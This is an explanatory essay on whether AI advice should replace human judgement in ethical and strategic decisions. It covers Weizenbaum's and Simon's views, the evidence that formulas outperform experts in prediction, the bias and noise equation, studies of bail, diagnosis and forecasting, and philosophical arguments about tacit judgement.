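# Human judgement and AI advice in ethical and strategic decisions

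## The question and the argument for replacing human judgement

Judgement means reaching a decision about a particular case when no rule settles it. A parent uses judgement when deciding at night whether a feverish child needs a doctor now or can wait until the surgery opens. Since the 1960s, philosophers, management scholars and computer scientists have argued over whether machines can make such decisions and whether people should let them. The argument now matters in practice because AI systems give advice on ethical decisions, which depend on what people owe one another, and on strategic decisions, which commit an organisation or a state to a course that is hard to reverse.

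Calculation, unlike judgement, derives an answer from stated inputs by a fixed procedure. When four friends split a restaurant bill, anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same figure. Optimisation is the search for the option that scores highest on a stated measure. A route planner optimises when it compares the roads between two towns and returns the quickest. Travel time is its objective function, the measure that an optimising system maximises or, in this case, minimises. If the motorway is quicker, the planner returns it even for a driver who prefers the coast road, unless the driver enters that preference.

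Deliberation is thinking over what to do, including what one wants and what the question is. A couple comparing two job offers may find that they are really deciding whether to live near one partner's mother. A person who defers stops deliberating and adopts someone else's conclusion because that person reached it, without seeing the reasons for it. Most drivers defer to a mechanic who says that their brakes are worn, and they are usually right to do so. AI advice is a recommendation from an AI system that a person may accept or reject. The person can deliberate about it or defer to it.

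### Can it, and should it?

Whether an AI system can do what human judgement does is a separate question from whether people should let it, and answering one does not settle the other. Even a model that predicted every citizen's vote without error would not justify cancelling the election. Conversely, a smoke alarm has none of a firefighter's judgement, but a family that waited for a firefighter's opinion before leaving the house would be foolish.

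Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* reports that people regularly take moral dilemmas to chatbots, and that many consider chatbots more trustworthy than other people. Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu tested four models (versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude) on choices between two things that people hold sacred, such as a programme for worker safety and one for environmental protection. The models rated these choices as very difficult but put human safety first almost every time. Kidd takes this uniformity as a sign that the models' ambivalence is superficial. He may be right, but a person with a settled principle would also choose the same way each time and might still find every case painful. Kidd calls the models outdated, so the experiment is better evidence about the advice people have already received than about the best systems of 2026.

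DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* lists current applications of AI to strategic decisions, including bargaining between armed states, crisis diplomacy, and efforts at the US Department of War to make the military more efficient. It is harder to establish how much weight any commander or negotiator gives to the AI's output.

### The argument for replacement

DeVita, a sceptic, gives a fair account of a proposal by the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg for deciding which patient receives a donated kidney. Researchers first survey people about which features of a patient matter morally. These include medical compatibility, age, health, the quality of the organ and time on the waiting list, but not race, gender or religion. People disagree about alcohol abuse and a record of violent crime. The designers then remove the effects of bias from the data,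 train a system on what remains, and constrain it with ethical rules. The system can then use the facts about particular patients to recommend who should come first. Unlike a doctor, it will not get tired by the end of a shift or favour a patient who resembles a relative. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the approach could extend to law, business and the military. DeVita adds that such a system would be especially useful when time is short, as in an emergency room.

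In DeVita's telling a human being still makes the final choice, so what the system supplies is AI advice. But if its recommendations really are better than the doctors' own, it is fair to ask why a doctor should be free to overrule them. The general argument for replacement has three premises:

1. People should judge a procedure by the decisions it yields (the results premise).
2. For decisions of a given kind, AI yields better ones than people do (the performance premise).
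3. Deferring to AI costs nothing that outweighs the gain (the cost premise).

If all three hold, people should defer to AI for decisions of that kind. The argument does not require AI to be better at everything, so it could succeed for allocating kidneys but fail for declaring war.

Deferring to AI can leave people worse off in three ways. They may get a worse decision now, because the advice is wrong and nobody catches it. They may become worse at making decisions, as a driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years no longer knows the way around town. Or they may miss something valuable in deciding for themselves, whatever they decide. A son who has an AI write his eulogy for his father may give a better speech and still have missed something, because the speech was his to write.

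Someone who thinks that only results matter has to count both a bad decision today and the bad decisions that lost ability will cause in ten years. On a strict reading of that view, the son's loss does not count at all. Anyone who raises the loss as an objection to replacement is therefore disputing how to judge a procedure, and better forecasts of results will not resolve that disagreement.

### Simon, Weizenbaum and the charge that machines only calculate

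Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI, supplied some of the dispute's early terms in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), which divided managers' decisions into programmed and unprogrammed ones. Programmed decisions, such as when a warehouse should reorder stock, follow a procedure the organisation has already worked out, while unprogrammed ones, such as how a company should set up its first factory abroad, might be too new or too complex for any existing procedure. The line between them can move because it depends on which procedures people have, and Simon expected computers to move it. *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which includes a part titled "Will the Corporation be Managed by Machines?", covers both techniques for programmed decisions and heuristic problem solving, which means searching by rules of thumb where no sure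 method exists.

Simon did not think a procedure could supply its own purposes. In a passage quoted at the start of Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024), he held that reasoning can begin only once it has inputs, including values to achieve as well as facts. Not everyone in his field was persuaded by his account of managers. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg later traced his doubts about Simon's view of intuition to his own *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977).

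Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the moral objection. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was startled by how quickly people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. He took the contrast from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had said that the American officials behind the Vietnam war "did not judge; they calculated". According to Just Tech's summary of the book, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which is the product of judgement.

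*The Limits of Computation* reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct. He argues that people still ought not to give computers such tasks, because they will reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become. Greater accuracy cannot answer this objection, because Weizenbaum rejects the results premise.

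Weizenbaum compared the computer to a sophisticated way of flipping coins. A defender of the results premise can reply that a coin is a bad procedure because its results are bad. Weizenbaum needs an example of a procedure that is accurate but still rests on an unacceptable basis. Suppose a parole board could forecast reoffending better by counting the convictions of the prisoner's father. Many people would refuse to keep a man in prison on that ground, however accurate the forecasts, so results are not all that matters to them. But this objection is not specific to computers. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls a more modest rule that Weizenbaum offered at a conference, that nobody should use computers to do what people ought not to do. By that standard, the parole board's method would be wrong even if it counted the convictions by hand. To support his larger claim, that computers reach their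 decisions "always and necessarily" on bases people should reject, Weizenbaum needs an argument about how computers work.

In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, the management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) distinguish judgement from what computers do, which they call "reckoning", a term they borrow from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Following John Dewey, they define judgement as taking account of social and historical context and drawing on imagination, reflection and empathy. Their main point is that reckoning needs its values in place before it starts, as one more kind of data, whereas people who judge find out which values are at stake while they examine the situation. A designer who wants an ethical system must therefore write the ethics down in advance, in a form the system can process. In their view, fixing the values this way removes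 what makes a decision a judgement.

They also fear that reckoning will displace judgement, because judgement can include reckoning but reckoning excludes judgement. This asymmetry alone does not justify the fear. If judgement can include reckoning, officials can use a forecast and still exercise judgement. The scholars themselves write that during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials in some countries kept questioning the data behind the epidemic models and weighing the social and economic consequences. In others, the reproduction number of the virus and the capacity of the health system determined the measures.

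*What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, a magazine version of the essay, presents their most serious case. It reports that the Dutch tax authorities relied on a flawed AI system to look for fraud in a child-benefit scheme, that some 40,000 families suffered unfairly, and that the government resigned in January 2021. A supporter of replacement can blame one bad system and ask for a better one. But den Hond and Moser argue in *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* that even error-free and unbiased output may change people's morality, because people's norms and their ways of deciding shape each other. This is an objection to the cost premise that no improvement in the software would answer. The evidence for it is weaker than the claim. One of the 2021 essay's examples is children who picked up a commanding tone from talking to voice assistants, which their parents found rude.

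### Programs that learn from examples

Weizenbaum wrote about hand-coded programs. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords on a list that Weizenbaum had ranked himself. He ranked "everybody" above "I", so ELIZA could respond to a complaint about everybody by asking who in particular the user had in mind. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, an extract from the book (Weizenbaum, 1976), describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe that acts out its script. According to a review from the time, reposted by akito-fujita (2023), the programs that most concerned Weizenbaum were simulations of human problem solving and programs that solved difficult problems by other methods.

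A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is built differently. Engineers choose a training objective and supply examples rather than writing a rule for each dilemma, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The examples can be human decisions. DeVita cites work by Binz and colleagues, who trained a model on about ten million choices people made in psychological experiments. The systems of 2026 also give written reasons for their recommendations.

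Moser and colleagues did discuss systems that learn, but argued that people still set the goal, the categories and the data. That reasonably described the image classifiers and game-playing programs they had in mind. It describes less well a model that, when asked about closing a hospital ward, can raise an objection nobody had listed. Their verdict that AI "will never be capable of judgment, only of reckoning" may still be true, but it now needs defending for such models.

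The fact that computer chips do arithmetic does not show that an AI system does not judge. DeVita notes that some neuroscientists might say the brain's neurons calculate probabilities, and few people would conclude from this that humans never judge. A machine's written reasons are also weak evidence that it does judge. DeVita cites a finding by Jin and colleagues that GPT-4, a model from 2023, often gave flawed clinical rationales for correct answers. Whether a system does what judgement does needs to be tested separately for each part of a decision.

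### An invented case: closing a maternity unit

A health board has to decide whether to close a small maternity unit. The example and all its figures are invented.

The unit handles 500 births a year, and the average family lives 15 minutes from it and 55 minutes from the nearest larger hospital. The board asks an AI model to compare keeping the unit open with closing it. The model forecasts serious harm to mother or baby in 6 of every 1,000 births at the unit, and in 4 of every 1,000 if the same families go to the larger hospital, including the risks of the longer journey. For 500 births, that is 3 cases a year if the unit stays open and 2 if it closes. Closure would also save £2 million a year. The model's objective function counts harm and money, and closure does better on both, so the model recommends closing the unit. Its report also lists the extra journey, 40 minutes each way, but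 the objective function gives it no weight.

Calculation (multiplying births by rates) and optimisation (picking the option with the better score) don't establish whether one fewer case of serious harm a year is worth 500 longer journeys in labour, or what else a town loses when its maternity unit closes. The board's decision has several parts, each of which tests a premise of the argument for replacement.

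| Working part | In the invented case | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Would closure really mean 2 cases of harm a year and not 3? | Performance |
| Tacit judgement | A senior midwife is sure that the forecast misses something but cannot fully say what | Performance |
| Weighing values | Someone has to set safety, money and travel against one another | Performance |
| Hesitating | The chair puts off the vote for a month | Cost |
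| Changing the question | A member asks whether the unit could stay open for low-risk births only | Results |
| Taking advice | Members vote for closure because the model advised it | Results |
| Reviewing the advice | A doctor checks the recommendation and can overrule it | Cost |
| Answering for the result | A baby comes to harm on the road, and the parents ask who decided | Cost |

Weighing values belongs with performance because a decision is "better" only by some measure, and the model's measure left out the journey. Changing the question bears on the results premise because the board's decisions can be compared with the model's only if both answer the same question. A member who asks about low-risk births is no longer answering the question the model received.

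## How well formulas and AI models predict, compared with experts

The strongest evidence for the performance premise, that AI yields better decisions than people do, comes from prediction, and much of it is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into a formula, and any other clerk would get the same answer. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

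*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the number of studies at 136 and the share that favoured clinicians at no more than 5%. Using the 47% figure, formulas did substantially better in roughly 64 studies, clinicians did better in about 7, and the two nearly tied in about 65. Near-ties also support replacing experts with formulas, since a formula costs less than an expert's time.

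The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts facing high-stakes cases would sometimes do better to use a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to work out, and to accept the result. On this evidence, such deference is often sensible. Bishop and Trout add that finding the formula takes some expertise.

### Why a crude formula beats the expert it copies

Most of these formulas are linear, meaning they multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that such formulas often predict well even when the weights are not the best possible ones.

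One of Dawes's examples came from his own department at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee had rated applicants for graduate study, and the teaching staff rated the same students a few years later. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dawes then took three facts from each student's file (a test score, college grades and how selective the college was), put them on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. That sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

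In other studies, researchers built a formula from the weights that best reproduced a person's past forecasts, without using the true outcomes. Surprisingly, the formula usually predicted the same cases better than the person did. The table gives the correlations between predictions and true outcomes in four studies that Dawes reports. For the last column, researchers fitted the weights to the true outcomes of some cases and tested them on others.

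| Forecast, and who made it | The people | Formula copied from them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (29 clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (80 students in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades (41 students in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

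The usual explanation was that the copy applies the expert's policy consistently. A psychologist may read the same test score differently after a run of severe cases, while the formula treats it the same way every time. Dawes and a colleague also tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. On average, these did about as well as the weights copied from experts. If experts also had a special skill in weighing facts, the copied weights should have done better.

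Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights tend to rank people in much the same order. If one formula counts the first of two unrelated facts double and another counts the second double, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80.

Experts can help with predictions even when they combine the facts badly, because they know which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, who all later died. The doctors recorded several features of each sample and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

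Formulas can also predict bankruptcy better than loan officers, although one study at first suggested otherwise. In that study, 43 officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% correctly on average, against 72% for the formulas that copied them. A later analysis, which rescaled the financial figures before building the formulas, reversed the result. Simply dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities got 80% right.

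Although this evidence shows that formulas predict better than experts, it doesn't show that they predict well. A university dean complained to Dawes that a formula's correlation of 0.4 was hardly better than the committee's 0.2, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation and the committee for 4%. Dawes replied that 16% is better than 4% and that much of the remainder may be luck, which no method can predict. He was right to prefer the formula, but anyone who relies on such a formula should expect it to be wrong about many individuals.

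### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give an equation that helps to explain why consistency counts for so much. Bias is the average error in a set of forecasts. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy every morning is biased. Noise is the scatter of the errors around that average, as when a scale gives a different weight each time the same person steps on it. The equation is:

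mean squared error = bias² + noise²

It holds because each error is *b* + *v*, where *b* is the bias and *v* is the difference between that error and the bias. The squared error is *b*² + 2*bv* + *v*². Over many cases, 2*bv* averages zero because *v* does, and the average of *v*² is the noise squared.

Suppose an expert forecasts how many beds a hospital will need each week. The expert's forecasts have no bias but a noise of 10 beds, so their mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. A formula that overshoots by exactly 6 beds every week has a mean squared error of 6² + 0² = 36. The formula has about a third of the expert's error, even though it is wrong every week and the expert is right on average.

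According to the equation, three equally noisy experts could beat the formula if they forecast independently, without conferring first, and the hospital averages their answers. Averaging reduces the noise squared from 100 to about 33, but the hospital has to pay all three experts.

A fixed formula has no noise, but a language model may have some. It can change its answer when a question is reworded without changing the meaning. Suppose a model has the formula's bias of 6 and a noise of 8. Its error is 36 + 64 = 100, no better than the single expert's. Averaging four independent runs cuts the noise squared to 16 and the error to 52. More runs cannot bring the error below 36, because every run has the same bias.

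The equation counts ten beds too many and ten too few as equally bad, but a hospital that has to turn patients away would not. Remus and Jenicke similarly criticised Dawes's use of correlations, saying he had ignored that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that they had not named any weighting of mistakes that would put the experts ahead. That is a fair reply about who predicts better, but the hospital still has to decide which mistake is worse.

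### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

In the admissions studies, nobody could know how the rejected applicants would have done. This problem is more troubling when a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In their simulation, following the model either cut these failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures. The model is now old, but the study remains important for how it dealt with the missing outcomes.

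Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants with identical records and releases the 100 whose families came to court. Ten of those 100 fail to return. A model that uses only the records will estimate everyone's risk at 10%, although the risk among the other 100 may be 30%. In that case, the judge used information that the model lacked, and the model would look better than it was.

The researchers dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because cases were assigned roughly at random. They started with the people lenient judges had released, since the records showed who had returned to court. They then had the model choose the riskiest of these people to jail until the share jailed matched that of the stricter judges. The model's choices led to better results than the stricter judges' decisions. This test cannot cover people whom even lenient judges jailed,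 so the full simulation had to estimate some outcomes.

The study also measured success by one result, but the judge may have had other concerns. A judge might release a mother partly to keep her children out of care. If she then misses her court date, the model's score improves relative to the judge's, but that doesn't prove the judge decided badly.

### Language models against doctors and forecasters

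More recent comparisons test language models, which can read case descriptions that nobody has turned into numbers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, presents 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description, asks questions, orders tests that each have a price, and then names the disease. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model got about 80% of the cases right, while 21 British and American doctors averaged 20%.

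The gap is very large, though the conditions exaggerated it. The doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, which they could use for a real patient. The journal also chooses cases because they are puzzling. Family doctors more often have to work out which of thirty people with a headache needs a scan, and the study didn't test that skill because every patient in it was ill. The study is good evidence that AI can diagnose rare diseases from a written record, but weaker evidence of how well it would do with a family doctor's usual patients.

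Forecasting public events allows a cleaner comparison, because nobody can look up the answer in advance. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and those of the professionals into another. A negative score means that the bots were less accurate. They scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and only −1.25 in spring 2026, when both teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

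The gap was even smaller in the summer, at −0.26. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a difference of this size is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. It also does not show that the two sides are equal. For spring, the range of plausible scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been somewhat better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the spring, and four of them did so in the summer.

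The Metaculus Cup is a separate, more open competition. Metaculus (2026) describes it as the site's most popular tournament for humans, and bots may enter but cannot win prizes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

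The Cup result shows that a cheap system can beat a large field, but the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. He also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions. The institute's result and the Metaculus team contests are better evidence than the Cup, and they suggest parity more than an AI lead.

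The same author thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. AI may therefore be worth using even if it is only as accurate as the human forecasters, since a town council that could never pay for them could afford it.

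AI forecasts are noisy too, and developers try to reduce the noise by averaging. Metaculus notes that the bot that won its spring tournament combined several runs. In the contest with the professionals, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Averaging reduces errors that differ between forecasters, but it cannot correct mistakes that poor forecasters share.

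### Broken legs, poor feedback and scarce data

Meehl gave an example of when an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but a psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg, the psychologist should ignore the formula. The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* explains that Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence, and so can rarely justify setting a sound formula aside.

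Experts who look for "broken legs", the exceptions a formula misses, will also see some that aren't real. Suppose a formula gets 20 of 100 cases wrong and an expert overrules it in 20 cases. If the formula was wrong in 5 of those and right in the other 15, the number of mistakes rises from 20 to 30. Dawes recalls a hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. Psychologists' errors were presumably less obvious, but none of the 29 psychologists in the original study had done better than the properly fitted formula.

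The broken-leg objection is weaker against language models when the exception is written down. A formula from the 1950s couldn't account for a broken leg unless someone had listed it in advance, but a language model can read about it in the notes. The objection still holds when nobody has recorded the fact, as when a nurse notices that a patient who always jokes with her has gone quiet.

The psychologist Gary Klein had admired the intuitions of experienced fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares does not, however confident the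 expert is.

Years of experience do not guarantee useful feedback. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who neglects customers he expects to tip badly, and then gets a small tip, which seems to prove him right. The admissions committee had a similar problem, because it never saw how the people it rejected would have done.

A machine that learns from examples also needs regular cues and accurate records of outcomes. But it can use weak patterns better than a person can, because it can search thousands of cases and apply what it finds every time. An expert's failure to meet the two conditions can therefore be a reason to use a formula, though replacing the expert won't help if the cues don't exist.

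The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different objection, to optimisation more than to machines. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that a simple rule can beat an optimised one when data are few. An optimising method fits its weights to the cases it has seen and, with few cases, it also fits their chance features. A different sample would have produced different weights, and this instability adds to the error as noise does. A rule that ignores most of the data is more biased but also more stable, so its total error can be lower.

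In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared a simple investment rule, splitting money equally among the available assets, with 14 models that used past returns to look for a better split. Across seven datasets, none of the models consistently beat the equal split. The researchers estimated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat it with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

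The same logic applies to the equal weights that Dawes used. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula to predict new cases better than equal weights. The psychosis study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients for each score, and fitted weights clearly predicted better. The studies of first-year grades had only 90 students for 10 facts, or 9 for each fact, and equal weights predicted better.

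An equal split is also a formula, and applying it takes no expertise, so none of this supports relying on unaided experts. Gigerenzer's argument is a reason to doubt that the most elaborately optimised method must give the best advice. A board with records of only a dozen similar decisions may do better with a short checklist than with a model tuned to those records.

### Which decisions have this kind of record

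The evidence for formulas and AI comes from decisions that people make repeatedly and whose results they can check fairly soon. A bank, for example, learns within three years whether a firm has failed. Some ethical decisions include such predictions. In the kidney proposal that DeVita describes, doctors could check forecasts of how long a transplanted organ would last against thousands of earlier transplants, but no later event would show whether a younger patient ought to come before one who has waited longer.

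Strategic decisions have fewer precedents. A government considering a blockade cannot study a thousand similar cases, and if it goes ahead, it will never see what would have happened otherwise. It can still break part of the decision into questions like those Metaculus asks, such as whether the price of oil will pass a certain level by June, and AI forecasts on those questions are worth considering. Hindustan Times points out that the Cup covers only about four months ahead, while many institutions need forecasts for years. A forecaster at the company Mantic thinks that people still forecast better over such periods, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

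Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they choose a particular option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was probably still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but they expected it to improve gradually. This is the most important gap in the forecasting record, because advice about a decision is nearly always conditional.

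The invented health board faces this difficulty. Its model forecasts 3 cases of serious harm a year if the maternity unit stays open and 2 if it closes. The model may have learned from a very large number of births, but the board needs to know the effect of closing the unit, and there have been far fewer closures of small units to learn from. If boards also tend to close units that are already short of staff, the model's forecast may mix the effects of short staffing with those of closure.

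The board also would not soon find out whether the forecast was right. Suppose that closure reduces harm to an average of 2 cases a year, and that cases occur independently. Chance would still produce 3 or more cases in about one year out of three. If closure made no difference and the average stayed at 3, there would be 2 or fewer cases in about two years out of five. The board could therefore learn very little from the first year's figures, and a chair who claimed that they proved the model right would be misleading the town.

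Even where the predictions are good, someone has to say which outcomes matter. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets without separating what a bullet does from what the city wanted it to do. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which effects mattered to them. The policymakers named how well a bullet stops someone from firing back, how badly it injures, and how much danger it poses to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each effect.

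The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each effect, so the researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. The ratings alone would have narrowed the choice to eight bullets, because each of the others was worse than another bullet on stopping power or harm and no better on the other measure. Choosing among those eight meant trading stopping power against harm, and the council could not have learned how to do that from knowing more about ballistics.

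## Tacit judgement and whether machines can learn it

In Dawes's Hodgkin's disease example, the formula worked only because doctors knew which features of a tissue sample to record. Many philosophers think that people can never fully write such knowledge down. If machines can do only what people write down for them, they will lack this knowledge, and the performance premise will fail for every decision that depends on it.

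### Why rules run out

Immanuel Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that applying a rule takes judgement. Suppose two parents tell a babysitter to ring them if anything serious happens. The child bumps his head, and the babysitter has to decide whether that is serious. If the parents had added that a bump is serious when the child seems unusually sleepy, she would still have to decide whether he is unusually sleepy for nine in the evening. Each further rule leaves her something else to judge, so at some point she must apply a rule without another rule to tell her how. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that improves with practice but cannot be learned from instructions. He thought a doctor could know all the rules in the textbook and still misapply them.

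Aristotle called a similar ability practical wisdom, by which he meant seeing what a particular situation calls for. He noticed that young people can be excellent at geometry but are rarely wise in this sense, because wisdom takes experience. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody could turn what a wise person knows into a set of rules, because however carefully someone wrote them, a case would eventually turn up in which following them to the letter was plainly wrong.

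During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, but he did not fire. The rules of war allowed the shot, but Orwell saw the man as a fellow creature. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) worry that a military targeting system would miss such details. It might correctly identify a man as a lawful target but miss anything that raises doubts about whether to attack him, because its designers cannot train it on every fact that might matter.

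The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that all skill involves tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example of people who can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, used this point to argue against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He and his brother Stuart later described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at a speed the instructor specifies. With practice the driver also listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear when it feels right. They denied that the expert is applying the beginner's rules faster. If they were right, programmers who asked experts for their rules were collecting rules the experts no longer used.

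### Learned systems also act without stated rules

A pocket calculator applies the rules of addition without consulting a further rule, because its circuits are built to do so. Kant's regress therefore shows that something other than a rule must ultimately apply the rules, but it doesn't specify what. A babysitter uses a trained sense of how a tired child behaves, while a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, uses numbers adjusted during training, which even the engineers who built it cannot read as rules.

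Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge was recognising faces, and computers have since learned to do this from labelled photographs, without anyone telling them how people do it. His example therefore now counts against using his work to set a limit on machines. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) extends the idea to law, where courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done. It proposes that language models may pick up the subtle and even self-contradictory patterns in people's everyday judgements of what is reasonable.

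Wood and Rebera reply that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways machines cannot, and that these abilities are uncodifiable. If people could codify them, they add, someone would probably have coded them into a machine already. But this shows at most that machines will acquire the abilities people can codify. They may also acquire abilities people cannot codify, as they did with face recognition. Wood and Rebera's own account of machine learning explains how, since they say that such systems form part of their programs from data, without a person necessarily knowing what they have learned.

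McDowell argued that wise judgement cannot be reduced to principles that a person could state and follow, and his claim is convincing. A trained network could be called a code in a broader sense, since its behaviour follows from a list of numbers and a fixed procedure for using them. A network that always agreed with a wise person would show that wise judgement can be codified in that sense, though nobody could become wise by reading the numbers. McDowell's claim gives no reason to think that a machine cannot learn from cases, which is how Aristotle thought people learn.

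Dreyfus anticipated this reply. When he reissued his book in 1992, he accepted that neural networks avoid the trouble with rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought a learner without human needs and a human body would often pick a pattern that no person would. Dörfler and Cuthbert, in *Dubito Ergo Sum* (2024), similarly argue that AI lacks the grounding in the senses on which human knowledge rests. Dreyfus's doubt is more useful for comparing decisions because researchers can test it by giving a trained system unfamiliar cases and checking whether its mistakes resemble human ones.

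### Whether it matters that a machine does not care

Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes people from machines differently in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the book from which Moser and colleagues took the word "reckoning". He accepts that learned systems handle a messy world better than hand-coded ones did, but denies that they judge, because they are not committed to the world their symbols are about. A person who judges cares whether a belief is true and gives it up when it does not fit the world.

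Suppose a hospital's records show that a patient went home at noon, but at three a nurse finds him asleep in a corridor. She recognises at once that the record is wrong, so she wakes him and then checks whether the hospital has lost track of anyone else. A system that works only from the records could not detect the error, because nothing in them shows that he is still there.

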